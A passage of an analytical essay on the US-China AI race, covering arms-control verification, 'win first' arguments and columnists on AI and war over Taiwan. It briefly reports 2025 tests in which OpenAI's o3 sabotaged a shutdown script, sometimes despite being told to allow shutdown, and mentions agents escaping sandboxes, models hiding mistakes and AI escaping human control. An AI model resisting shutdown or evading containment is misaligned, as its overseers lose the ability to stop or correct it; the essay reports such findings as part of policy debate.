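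On verification, they argue that there is nothing useful to inspect. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and no inventory changes. Cooperation may even spread the danger. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which he proposed in 1953, shared nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States act alone instead, denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise for as long as it can. They put the useful life of these chokepoints at five to ten years. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes the argument about verification, with their editing. The argument has to stand on its merits either way, but it's an unusual witness to call against AI arms control.)

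Even if they're right that China would cheat, it matters what America would lose by signing. If China ignored a hotline, America would lose almost nothing. China couldn't secretly break a ban like Mallaby's on releasing powerful models for download. But if both countries agreed to halt frontier development and only America did, its loss could be enormous. The risk of cheating is therefore a strong objection to a halt that nobody can verify, but a weak one to most of what Kissinger and Allison asked for.

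The history is also less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. By their own account, other countries knew that Germany was violating Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so better inspection wouldn't have helped. The Soviet Union's huge secret biological weapons programme supports their case better, since it went ahead despite a convention banning such weapons. Yet *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that even this convention was worth having, noting that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists couldn't admit to working on them. A ban can make a weapon rarer without stopping every cheat. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage one cheat can do, and with superintelligence it might be a great deal.

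I think the best reply to Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is that their own alternative, denying China computing power, also requires monitoring. It means knowing where the chips are, including those already abroad, and who is renting them. They admit that enforcement has gaps: Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations sought such chips through cloud services. An agency that could close those gaps would have much of the information a treaty inspector needs. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that partial denial still slows China, whereas partial compliance with a treaty might slow only America. That's a fair point about a halt, but it doesn't show that computing power is impossible to monitor.

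Their plan also does little about one of the dangers they describe. They cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They acknowledge that the tests were contrived, but conclude that AI is developing "a mind of its own" and then recommend that America go as quickly as possible. If AI is developing a mind of its own, keeping chips from China won't protect America from its own systems.

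## What is the argument that America must win first?

Some columnists argue that AI will soon help to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. The United States, they say, must not slow down. Marc Thiessen made this case in The Washington Post on 17 September 2026, in a column headed "The AI danger that matters most? Falling behind China". The argument is strong against a halt that only Americans observe, but much weaker against short delays for safety testing. It also has a serious problem if nobody can control AI that improves itself.

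### How a lead could become permanent

Thiessen begins with recursive self-improvement, which had alarmed Amodei a few days earlier. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a country with a small lead should pull further ahead, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. So if America froze development while China carried on, it could give Beijing lasting power.

His main expert is the president of Anduril, an American defence company. Someone in that job should know a lot about military technology, but the company also stands to win contracts if Washington acts on the warning.

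Specialists with no connection to Anduril share the premise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026), researchers and industry experts think the first company to master recursive self-improvement could pull too far ahead for its competitors to catch up. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* makes the case more dramatically, saying that Xi is building "a superweapon" and that every American delay helps him.

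But self-improving AI would not be enough to make a lead permanent. Suppose that AI doubles in ability every four months in both countries, and that China is six months behind. American systems would stay nearly three times as capable, but China would reach every level six months after America. If progress speeds up as AI takes over the research, China should go through the same acceleration six months later. To stay ahead for good, America would have to use those six months to keep China from making the same progress. It might buy up the world's chips with its AI profits, or use its AI to sabotage Chinese laboratories. China would likewise have to hold America back to make its own lead permanent. So the fear of never catching up, which either country can have, is largely a fear of what the leader would do to the other.

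Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes the related objection that AI has no single threshold that makes its owner all-powerful, and that rivals can copy what the leader does. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* adds that one country can break away only with a breakthrough it can defend, which may not exist. Neither point shows that a permanent lead is impossible. America didn't attack the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, and an AI very good at hacking might give a leader an easier way to stop a rival than bombing it.

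Thiessen also made his case easier by arguing against a freeze, which neither Amodei nor Friedman had asked for. That same week, the American Enterprise Institute, where Thiessen is a fellow, published a commentary titled *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), which contradicts his conclusion in its title. The commentary's condition for slowing down is that Washington get serious about ensuring that China holds back too.

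### The executives' version

Company executives had made an earlier form of the argument in opinion pages, where they described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in The Washington Post in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would lead and spread the benefits, or authoritarian governments would use AI to cement and expand their power. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024), a Fortune report, quotes him as writing, "There is no third option". Altman feared that such governments would force companies to hand over their users' data and build new cyberweapons of their own.

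To keep the lead, he wanted tighter security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways for the world to set norms for AI. One of his models for setting norms was ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, which has no power to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system.

Other outcomes are possible. AI could escape everyone's control, or an American company could build a very powerful system without answering to voters. "Democratic" describes the country where OpenAI is based, but the public doesn't elect OpenAI's board.

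Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* ("America's anti-American AI companies"), agree with Altman that a world in which Beijing dominated AI would have more censorship and surveillance. But they say the demand that rules not slow America down often becomes a demand that democratic institutions step aside and let a handful of companies decide. They also think America would lose a race to the bottom, because the Chinese state can order companies and agencies to share people's financial, travel and health data. In their view, liability, testing and courts are advantages, since a hospital is more likely to buy a system if patients can challenge its decisions.

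Six months after Altman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a similar case in The Wall Street Journal. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 the leading companies' AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most of science and engineering. They asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses contained in a data center" that could design weapons or cure diseases. They wrote that the first nations to build such systems "will gain a strategic advantage", in a passage that one of the speakers read out on CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework*, a podcast from a Washington think tank.

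People who argued that America must win first wanted active AI development at home and strong export controls on chips. The controls suited Anthropic, which sells AI, because they held back its Chinese competitors. They went against the interests of Nvidia, which sells chips.

Anthropic kept up this argument. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) also described the future as a choice between democratic and authoritarian values, and said the Biden administration hadn't done enough to extend America's lead. He most wanted the senators to remember his point about access to advanced chips. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic still called it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. It feared the party would use AI for repression on a new scale.

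After a summit in India in February 2026, Robert Wright's newsletter NonZero observed that Altman and Amodei, who reportedly loathe each other, agreed that American AI had to advance very fast. By September Amodei had partly abandoned that view, since he still wanted a lead but also wanted to use some of it.

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer, the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote less than two months later, warns that a bid for an AI monopoly invites sabotage. That warning doesn't strictly contradict the advertisement, but it is an important qualification that the advertisement lacked.

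A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but before September 2026 these executives had not concluded on the opinion pages that beating China required their own companies to slow down. The government can also be selective about motives. When AI companies asked for regulation that month, Vice President Vance called it a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Anyone who distrusts the companies' requests for regulation because of their commercial interests should apply the same suspicion to their arguments for moving faster.

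### What the columnists did with it

VandeHei and Allen wrote in their June 2025 Axios column that America would either keep its economic and AI advantages or face "the possibility of a world dominated by communist China". They reported this as a belief that Trump, Biden and "virtually every person studying the geopolitical chessboard" shared, which removed the need to argue for it. But Chan and Edelman expressed doubts on the Brookings podcast, so the consensus wasn't quite as broad as the column claimed.

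Newt Gingrich (2026), the former Republican speaker of the House, warned in his New York Sun column *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race* that falling behind would threaten national security and weaken the economy. He wrote it six weeks before Amodei's essay, so the worry didn't begin as a reply to that essay. When the essay appeared, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's instincts against it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd.

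In *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, published in Hindustan Times the week of the September summit, a regular columnist reached a similar conclusion for very different reasons. He expects a slow, bumpy transition because AI trained on text lacks the practical knowledge people pick up with their hands, and shortages of chips and electricity will hold it back further. OpenAI's Astra model drew a plan of a jet engine for one user, but building a factory to make the engine would be much harder. He wants American laboratories to keep working because AI is already "out of the bag globally", and Americans need to understand abilities that are coming anyway. Investors won't pay for that research, he adds, if the companies can't sell the results.

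This argument is more modest than Thiessen's and in some ways better, because it doesn't require a lead to last forever. But it also gives less reason for urgency, because if progress is slow and full of obstacles, a few months of caution are unlikely to decide who rules the world.

The bleakest version of this argument came in October. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have. According to the article's summary, the realistic path is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". Unlike most people who want America to win, Laffin openly expects catastrophes. But Americans don't need to agree on morality to require a company to test whether its agents can get out of a sandbox, just as they already inspect aeroplanes despite their disagreements.

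Politicians have reduced this argument to slogans. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period". On 21 September he posted a version without the "probably", "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China, but it may harm* (2026), and he told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

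His administration's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, objects that the space race had an obvious end, the Moon landing, while AI has none. A country with a better model this spring still has to make another one by autumn. Lawfare also argues that the word "race" makes a marginal benefit seem like an absolute duty, so that officials stop weighing the downsides of speed as they would for any other technology.

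The argument had earlier been used to oppose a pause in research. By December, according to Williams (2026) in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, Trump was also using competition with China to defend the reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia.

### Three claims that need separating

People who say America must win usually argue that China would misuse a lead, that a lead would allow time for safety work, and that America would lose its lead if it slowed down at all. Someone can believe any one of these claims and reject the others.

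I can easily believe that China would misuse a lead. A government that already censors and watches its citizens would probably use better AI to do more of both, and Wang and Bequelin say so while arguing for tighter rules on American companies. This is a reason to want China not to dominate AI, but it doesn't settle how fast America should go. Someone who accepts it could favour a binding agreement or, like Amodei, tighter chip controls combined with slower American development.

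A lead in AI improves safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and its testers find that a new model hides its mistakes. The company can take two months to find out why and still be ahead. If it releases the model at once to protect its lead, the lead has not improved safety.

The claim that a lead gives America time to work on safety conflicts with the claim that any slowdown loses the lead. If America can never slow down without losing its lead, it can never use that lead for safety. A columnist who thinks Chinese dominance is worse than any accident can resolve the conflict by dropping the safety claim, but one who wants the lead for the sake of safety has to say when America should use it, and how much of it.

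The claim that any slowdown loses the lead is also arithmetically wrong. A month of testing wouldn't use up a six-and-a-half-month lead, though a year's halt would. The scholar writing in The Conversation goes further and argues that slowing American AI would slow China's as well. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, reasons that Chinese companies learn a great deal by distilling American models and so move largely at the American pace.

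This argument has some merit, but it has limits. A company that copies the leader can keep going until it reaches the leader's level, so America would lose some of its lead before China had to slow down. As American companies get better at preventing distillation, they will protect their lead, but China's pace will also depend less on theirs, which weakens the argument that slowing down is safe.

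### Is the race a con or a wager?

Chris Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and now sits on the board of a political fundraising group that supports AI regulation. He calls the China argument "a self-serving con". He says the real motive is *accelerationism*, the belief that technology should always advance as quickly as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen expressed this belief in a 2023 manifesto, writing that a preventable death caused by delaying AI "is a form of murder". Hyams thinks the accelerationists saw that this would never persuade voters who worried about AI, and so switched to the China argument.

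The dates don't fit very well, since Mark Zuckerberg was already warning senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, five years before the manifesto. It seems more likely that technology companies have long used China as one argument among several, and now rely on it more because the others have become unpopular. In any case, people's reasons for making an argument don't determine whether it is true.

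Hyams makes a stronger argument when he compares the administration's words with its actions. It warned of a Chinese victory, yet it had reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and he says that officials who truly feared China wouldn't be "arming" it. This criticism was fair at the time, but it weakened somewhat in November, when Washington restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies abroad. It also applies more to the government than to columnists such as Thiessen, who have no role in selling chips or licensing their export.

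Thiessen also says China isn't close to catching up, because its companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. That figure leaves out the capacity they rent. If America is that far ahead, there is less reason to expect that China could build a dangerous system first, and America has more room to slow down than he allows.

His history is the weakest part of the article. He writes that after the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, America didn't open-source nuclear technology or pay private companies to build weapons as fast as they could, and instead led a great effort at global cooperation. The contrast with private companies is good, but the arms race continued alongside that cooperation, so the Cold War is a poor example of two countries deciding not to race.

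Harold James, a historian at Princeton, thinks Trump and Xi are sincere. In an article that appeared in German around the time of the summit, he writes that each leader has bet on AI to solve a problem at home. America's public debt has passed $40 trillion, and interest accounts for almost a fifth of government spending. Voters won't accept the taxes or spending cuts needed to control the debt. A huge rise in productivity would ease it without either, and Elon Musk has said that without AI and robots the country will go bankrupt. China's population may fall from 1.4 billion to about 1.26 billion by 2050, so it hopes robots will replace the missing workers.

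If James is right, America's debt, as well as its fear of China, keeps it from slowing down. It would still have to pay the interest even if Beijing made a perfectly verified promise to slow down too. Columnists on both sides tend to miss this because they look for the causes of the race in the relationship between the two countries.

James calls the race itself the third and most dangerous bet, a "doomsday wager" that only victory counts. He concedes that people who work on the most advanced models generally think catastrophe is much less likely than a good outcome. But hardly anyone doubts that AI without safeguards could threaten humanity's existence, and people will give up safeguards if they believe that keeping them means losing a contest in which they could lose everything.

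He compares this to the old defence of Stalin, that rapid modernisation was worth terrible suffering. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because Stalin's victims suffered from what his government chose to do to them, while no one building AI intends a disaster. But Stalin also justified his haste by a race, saying in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or be crushed by them. Leaders who believe something like that can justify almost any suffering, usually by people who have had no say.

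### American restraint doesn't bind China

The best reply to Hyams and James is that an American law can slow American companies but has no authority over Chinese ones. If the United States stopped training larger models tomorrow, a laboratory in Hangzhou could keep going, and the world might get the same dangerous system a year or two later, under China's control. The United States would have made a real sacrifice and perhaps gained only a delay.

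Even critics of the race accept that America can't simply stop while China continues. Bauschard (2026) begins *The Race to What?*, a long attack on Amodei's claims about China, by agreeing on this point. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes the same problem for companies and countries. A company that delays a product or spends heavily on safety may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies may fall behind one that doesn't, so both have a reason to continue even if they see the danger.

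This reply defeats the case for a long halt that only America observes, but not the case for a joint one, because its objection is that China wouldn't take part. The natural remedy is to try to include China. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify a deal. That is a serious objection, although the earlier comparison with arms control showed that checks on the largest data centres may be feasible. Trump's position was harder to defend. He rejected slowing down because China would gain, but he also rejected international control, which is the only way of slowing down that would bind China too.

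The argument that America must win first is also a weak objection to rules that protect America whatever China does. A test of whether a model's agents obey orders, a duty to report break-ins, and better security against theft would all be worth having in a race. Anyone who thinks a six-month lead is vital should favour making it hard to steal, because America could lose the race through theft.

### What if nobody can control it?

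When a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in late 2024, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark responded that "An AGI race is a suicide race", a line quoted in Common Dreams. It's as much a slogan as Trump's, and it assumes that nobody will be able to control AGI. But if he is right, it doesn't matter who wins, because American developers would be no more able to control AGI than Chinese ones, and racing to build it first would only bring it sooner.

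Bauschard asks people who want America to win why they assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to sweep aside factories, alliances and armies. The Los Angeles Times reports that the companies expect self-improving AI to put the winner beyond its rivals' reach, but also fear that it will escape human control.

If control turns out to be easy, the case for winning is strong, because it matters a great deal who builds such a system first. If control is impossible, the only thing that helps is not building the system. The difficult case is where control is possible but takes time and care. A careful developer might then succeed where a careless one would fail, so it would be reasonable to want the careful one ahead, which is roughly Amodei's view. But this supports America only if American companies are more careful, and they can't be if the government answers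 every request for more time by saying that China is catching up.

Someone who agrees with Thiessen could reply that failures to control AI may do limited damage. Agents might break into some companies and cost billions of dollars, as Amodei fears, but the world would recover, whereas it might never recover from Chinese dominance. Laffin's hope for small catastrophes is much the same argument. The incidents so far have been survivable, and I think this is the best defence of Thiessen's view and could turn out to be correct.

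The claim that AI catastrophes would be small fits badly with the start of Thiessen's argument, though. He needs AI to improve itself so fast that a country which falls behind can never catch up, and an AI that powerful is unlikely to fail only in small ways. If progress is slower, as the columnist in Hindustan Times expects, failures may well stay small, but a country that fell behind could also catch up. A writer who claims both that the lead would be permanent and that catastrophes would be small has to explain how people would stay in control of a system far ahead of every rival, and winning the race doesn't solve that problem.

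## How did national-security columnists write about AI and war with China?

Columnists who cover defence and intelligence wrote about AI mainly as a weapon. They usually had in mind a war over Taiwan, and worried that China would fight it with huge numbers of cheap, intelligent machines while America relied on a few expensive ships and aircraft. Some also feared that AI would start or widen a war nobody wanted. Weapons that react faster than the enemy's would help with the first worry but worsen the second, because they leave people less time to notice a mistake.

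### David Ignatius, before and after ChatGPT

David Ignatius of The Washington Post was writing about AI and war with China years before most columnists took an interest in AI. In the summer of 2018 he attended the annual meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, where current and former security officials discuss defence. His column *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers* described weapons that combined AI, cyberattack and robots, and concluded that China was "poised to dominate" future warfare. He asked whether the US Navy would still be launching aircraft carriers in 2048, even though they were already highly vulnerable.

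His evidence that China was ahead in AI was weak. Chinese companies had won an object-detection competition two years in a row, which is somewhat relevant to targeting but is little evidence that an army can use the technology. He had better evidence about what the Pentagon bought. Christian Brose, then a senior Senate aide, told the meeting that America had a small number of costly crewed systems and needed a large number of cheap, autonomous, expendable ones.

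*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) relies on Brose as its expert for the claim that a lost lead in AI can never be recovered. Brose is now president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. He recommended cheap autonomous weapons before he had any to sell, which counts a little in his favour. But his 2018 argument was about buying the wrong weapons, and it doesn't depend on the much bolder claim that a lost lead is permanent.

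Ignatius also reported a warning from Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, that AI weapons would bring "important new risks of loss of control". Danzig wanted designers to plan for failure. Ignatius called Danzig's paper brilliant, but he ended the column by calling for the armed forces to modernise faster and didn't ask whether haste would make accidents more likely.

By November 2022, accidents had become the main concern. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Ignatius reported on a forum held at Washington National Cathedral two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kissinger, then 99, said AI might find devastating moves in war that no human would consider, as it had in chess, and that it could pick its own targets, unlike a nuclear weapon.

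Kissinger wanted President Biden to tell Xi that neither country could gain a lasting advantage in AI-driven warfare, so they should agree not to fight a high-tech war against each other. Each country would then set up a small institution to inform its leader of the dangers and keep in touch with its counterpart. One obstacle, Ignatius noted, was that China refused to discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had as many as the United States and Russia. A year later, Kissinger and Graham Allison developed the proposal into their plan for arms control.

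Nobody in the column disagrees with Kissinger. The other speakers, Eric Schmidt and a White House adviser, shared his concern, and the forum was part of a programme named after Ignatius's parents. Schmidt had also been Kissinger's guide to AI. He later co-wrote the paper on deterrence by sabotage, and he chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank whose report *Offset X Evolved* (2025) opens with an imagined "Taiwan War of 2027" and recommends changes to weapons production and doctrine. The scenario and the remedies therefore circulated among a fairly small group of people.

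A month after the forum, Ignatius watched officers in Kyiv use software from the American company Palantir to study a map of the front at Bakhmut, overlaid with intelligence from commercial satellites. He described this in *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, which presents AI as an advantage in finding targets. For its companion piece, *A “Good” War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening*, he visited Ukrainian recruits at a camp in Britain, where instructors had dug 300 yards of trenches. He wrote that the digital battlefield had not replaced the real one.

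David Ignatius seems to rate China's overall strength lower than he did in 2018. A hostile article, *The Washington Post’s David Ignatius Underestimates Xi Jinping* (2026), quotes him writing in May of that year that China "isn't as strong as it appeared in Beijing".

### What the Iran war was supposed to prove about Taiwan

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and writers soon applied the lessons to China. According to the Washington Post opinion article *How America can remain the world's AI superpower* (2026), AI made more than 1,000 precise strikes possible in the opening hours by helping American planners interpret satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. The article argues that the side that better integrates AI into its forces could win a clash in the Taiwan Strait.

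The columnist, a professor at Johns Hopkins and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, treats AI mostly as an advantage to secure. In Al-Ittihad's Arabic version, published in the United Arab Emirates, he calls for a "grand bargain" in which the government helps AI companies get energy and skilled workers, and the companies help it review new models and limit the spread of dangerous abilities. He also wants tax breaks for companies with strict safety standards. He warns against a race that harms both countries, but lists this last among his five challenges.

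The same article mentions that Iran struck data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. In Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Schmidt had suggested that data centres might look like targets, and that the United States, China and Russia should be discussing this. The strikes show that data centres are exposed even to a country much weaker than China. But they took place during a war that was already under way, so they aren't evidence that a country would start one to stop a rival's AI project.

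Max Hastings, a British military historian with a syndicated column, was more worried about the war's cost. In NDTV's *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*, he writes that America pays about $4 million to shoot down an Iranian Shahed drone that costs between $7,000 and $35,000. Even at the higher price, America spends more than 100 times as much as Iran. The war had used up about half of America's Patriot missiles, leaving the country badly prepared for a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

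Most of Hastings's argument has little to do with AI. He calls the drones low-tech, and cheap drones flying to fixed coordinates would exhaust a stock of missiles just as well as AI-guided ones. He brings in AI separately, as "the monster in the room", because Chinese companies copy American models at a fraction of the cost and the Chinese armed forces will use the results.

He compares the contest to the naval race that followed the launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The British battleship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and Britain and Germany then raced to outbuild each other until they went to war in 1914. The comparison suits the United States, which has the leading navy and so the most to lose when ships go out of date. It is less encouraging about arms races, because although Britain won, it spent a quarter of its state budget on warships, neglected its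 army and still had to fight.

Hastings thinks attempts to regulate AI internationally "seem bound to fail", but says humanity's chances depend on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. These positions are compatible, because each nuclear power could keep AI out of its own launch decisions whatever the others did.

### Charles Ferguson's forecast

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that AI is changing which countries count as military powers. He says that, nuclear weapons aside, power will depend on drone factories, AI and the computers to run it, training data, and a government that can overcome resistance from its own generals and contractors.

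He gives practical reasons for putting AI in charge of weapons. No human staff could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. AI is already better than people at finding targets and evading defences, and only AI could respond in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. Chips are also becoming cheap enough to put in every drone, which would let drones keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links.

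He expects China to gain most, because it dominates drone manufacturing and its AI industry is close to matching America's. But China hasn't fought a war since 1979, so it lacks battlefield data, while America could get the world's best data from Ukraine. Ferguson is most alarmed by America's low drone production. The Pentagon planned to reach 300,000 military drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026 and Chinese manufacturers between 8 and 15 million. These figures are rough. Hastings puts Ukrainian production at four million a year, and the Chinese total presumably includes many drones for photographers and farmers. Even by Hastings's estimate, Ukraine makes more than ten times as many drones as the Pentagon planned.

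Paul Scharre (2026), an analyst of military technology, argues from the same wars that cheap drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight". Ferguson calls the idea that drones inherently favour smaller countries "flatly wrong". He predicts that enormous drone forces run from data centres will replace today's improvised ones, just as a few giant firms took over the internet.

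Ukraine and Iran both did better than their size would suggest, which fits Scharre's account. Ferguson puts this down to Russian incompetence and American obsolescence. He may be right, but then no war has yet shown the great-power advantage he predicts. If Scharre is right, cheap drones could help Taiwan hold off its much larger neighbour, whereas on Ferguson's view they could help China overwhelm the island.

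Ferguson doubts that arms control can work for AI. Drone designs, chips and downloadable models are already widespread, software is easy to hide, and inspections would give each side a chance to spy on the other. He therefore rejects both a treaty against lethal AI drones and trading export controls for a safety agreement. He is open to narrow cooperation, for example to prevent AI from accidentally triggering a war.

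His case is strong for the drones themselves, because a software update that no inspector would see might remove an aircraft's need for a human operator. It's weaker for the systems that would command the drones, because he expects these to rely on massive data centres, the part of AI that outsiders can most easily find. He discloses that he owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, some of which could profit from the huge investment he says superpowers will need.

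### How could AI widen a war by accident?

Suppose China is holding a large naval exercise around Taiwan and American ships are nearby. An accident might then grow like this:

1. Decisions get faster. Both sides let AI run their air defences, because people can't react quickly enough to thousands of incoming drones.
2. People have less time to check what the machines are doing, and jamming may cut them off altogether. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that America needs fully autonomous weapons there precisely because communications may be impossible.
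3. A system misreads a signal. A Chinese drone loses its radio link and drifts towards an American ship, whose defences take this for the start of an attack and shoot it down.
4. The other side responds. Nearby Chinese drones register the shot as hostile and attack the ship. By the time the commanders hear about it, sailors are dead and each government has evidence that the other attacked.

A guest on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez asks how anybody would control escalation in a war fought at superhuman speed, or end it, and admits that "we don't have good answers". A few spare minutes mattered in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. A system programmed to respond immediately would have left no time for that judgment.

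The second step hasn't fully happened yet. Al-Ittihad's July 2026 article on autonomous drones describes new American combat aircraft that make hundreds of decisions in fractions of a second as they manoeuvre and evade, but a person still decides whether to fire. The fourth step isn't inevitable. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the first exchange destroys only machines, leaders may find it easier to forgive. AI that correctly identifies a stray drone could also prevent a mistake that a tired sailor would make.

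War games offer some evidence about what AI might advise. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, play strategic decision-makers. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) calls what she saw "a disturbing pattern". Newer models have long since replaced these, so the games are a weak guide to what current systems would do. They also test a different danger, because the models acted as leaders, whereas in the example above the leaders are human and find out too late.

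The drone article calls a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and proposes international red lines instead. Under these, weapons could not select and attack people on their own, a person would have to be able to stop any lethal operation, and nobody could use autonomous weapons in attacks that threaten civilians or critical infrastructure. A strategy article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, also lists "inadvertent military escalation" among AI's dangers and recommends targeted agreements like those of the Cold War.

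### Is the battlefield effect overstated?

Armed forces may absorb AI too slowly for small differences between models to matter. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls America's lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence official, says in the article that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems.

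If the Pentagon needs three years to put a model to use, the military case against a short slowdown is weaker, because a two-month delay for safety testing would hardly change the balance in the Taiwan Strait. This reasoning is less reassuring about China, because the article predicts that Beijing will bring its technology companies into military work more easily than Washington can.

The Iran war also supports the sceptics. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed there even with AI's help. Hastings similarly observes that Iran survived the heaviest fire America and Israel could direct at it. The Washington Post article counts the first hours' strikes as a triumph for AI, while Ferguson blames the defeat on too little AI. AI could well have helped planners find 1,000 targets quickly without making Iran's government any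 more willing to give in.

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to strengthen cyber defence more than offence, because it is good at detecting intruders but struggles with deception. He published this in early April, just as the AI model Mythos was appearing. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, which seriously tests his argument but doesn't refute it by itself, because a hacker who finds a flaw still has to get in and stay hidden.

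Secrecy makes claims about military AI hard to judge. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, complains that the debate lacks basic facts about which AI systems armed forces use and whether those systems work at all. Officials and contractors supply much of what columnists know, and both have reasons to make the systems sound impressive.

### A war between states

These columns describe a different danger from the one in warnings about superintelligence. In the bleak scenario that McGee summarises, people build a "God in a box" and it decides to wipe them out. In a war over Taiwan, machines could help lead two governments into disaster without being especially intelligent or wanting anything, even if they worked roughly as their designers intended. Danzig's accidents also involve a loss of control, but the cause is bad design and haste rather than a system that outwits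 its makers.

National-security writers propose new procurement (cheaper weapons in larger numbers), new doctrine (rules about how forces fight and when a person must approve an attack) and ways for leaders to reach each other in a crisis. These measures would do little about an AI system that its own developers couldn't control, and slowing down the most advanced models, as Amodei wants, would do little about drones that need only "good enough" AI. Robert Wright complains in his NonZero newsletter that the foreign-policy establishment, including influential media figures, has thought far less creatively about AI than an earlier generation did about the atomic bomb. His criticism is somewhat unfair to Danzig and Kissinger, but it fits the columns that mostly ask for more drones.

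Some of the most practical questions about control came up in Washington rather than the Taiwan Strait. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to lift all safeguards on its technology or lose a $200 million contract. Hennigan (2026), in *Why Did Trump Go to War With Anthropic?*, called this an attempt to coerce the company into giving the armed forces "a blank check". Hastings also distrusts the administration, but finds it hard to deny the Pentagon such technology while China is developing its own. His reasoning could justify removing almost any safeguard, since China will presumably always be developing new technology.

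Buying more autonomous weapons can also undermine the rules meant to make them safe. The Belfer Center's report calls for drones that can complete a mission after jamming has cut them off from their operators. Once cut off, such a drone can't receive an order to stop, so it would violate the red lines in Al-Ittihad, which require that a person be able to stop any lethal operation.

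## Are the United States and China running the same race?

The United States and China both want the best AI models, but China puts more of its effort into using AI in factories and other industries. On most tests in the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. Friedman and Thiessen both treat the two countries as competing for the same goal. Whether a deal can work depends less on who is ahead than on how much either country would gain by racing while the other held back.

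### How far behind is China?

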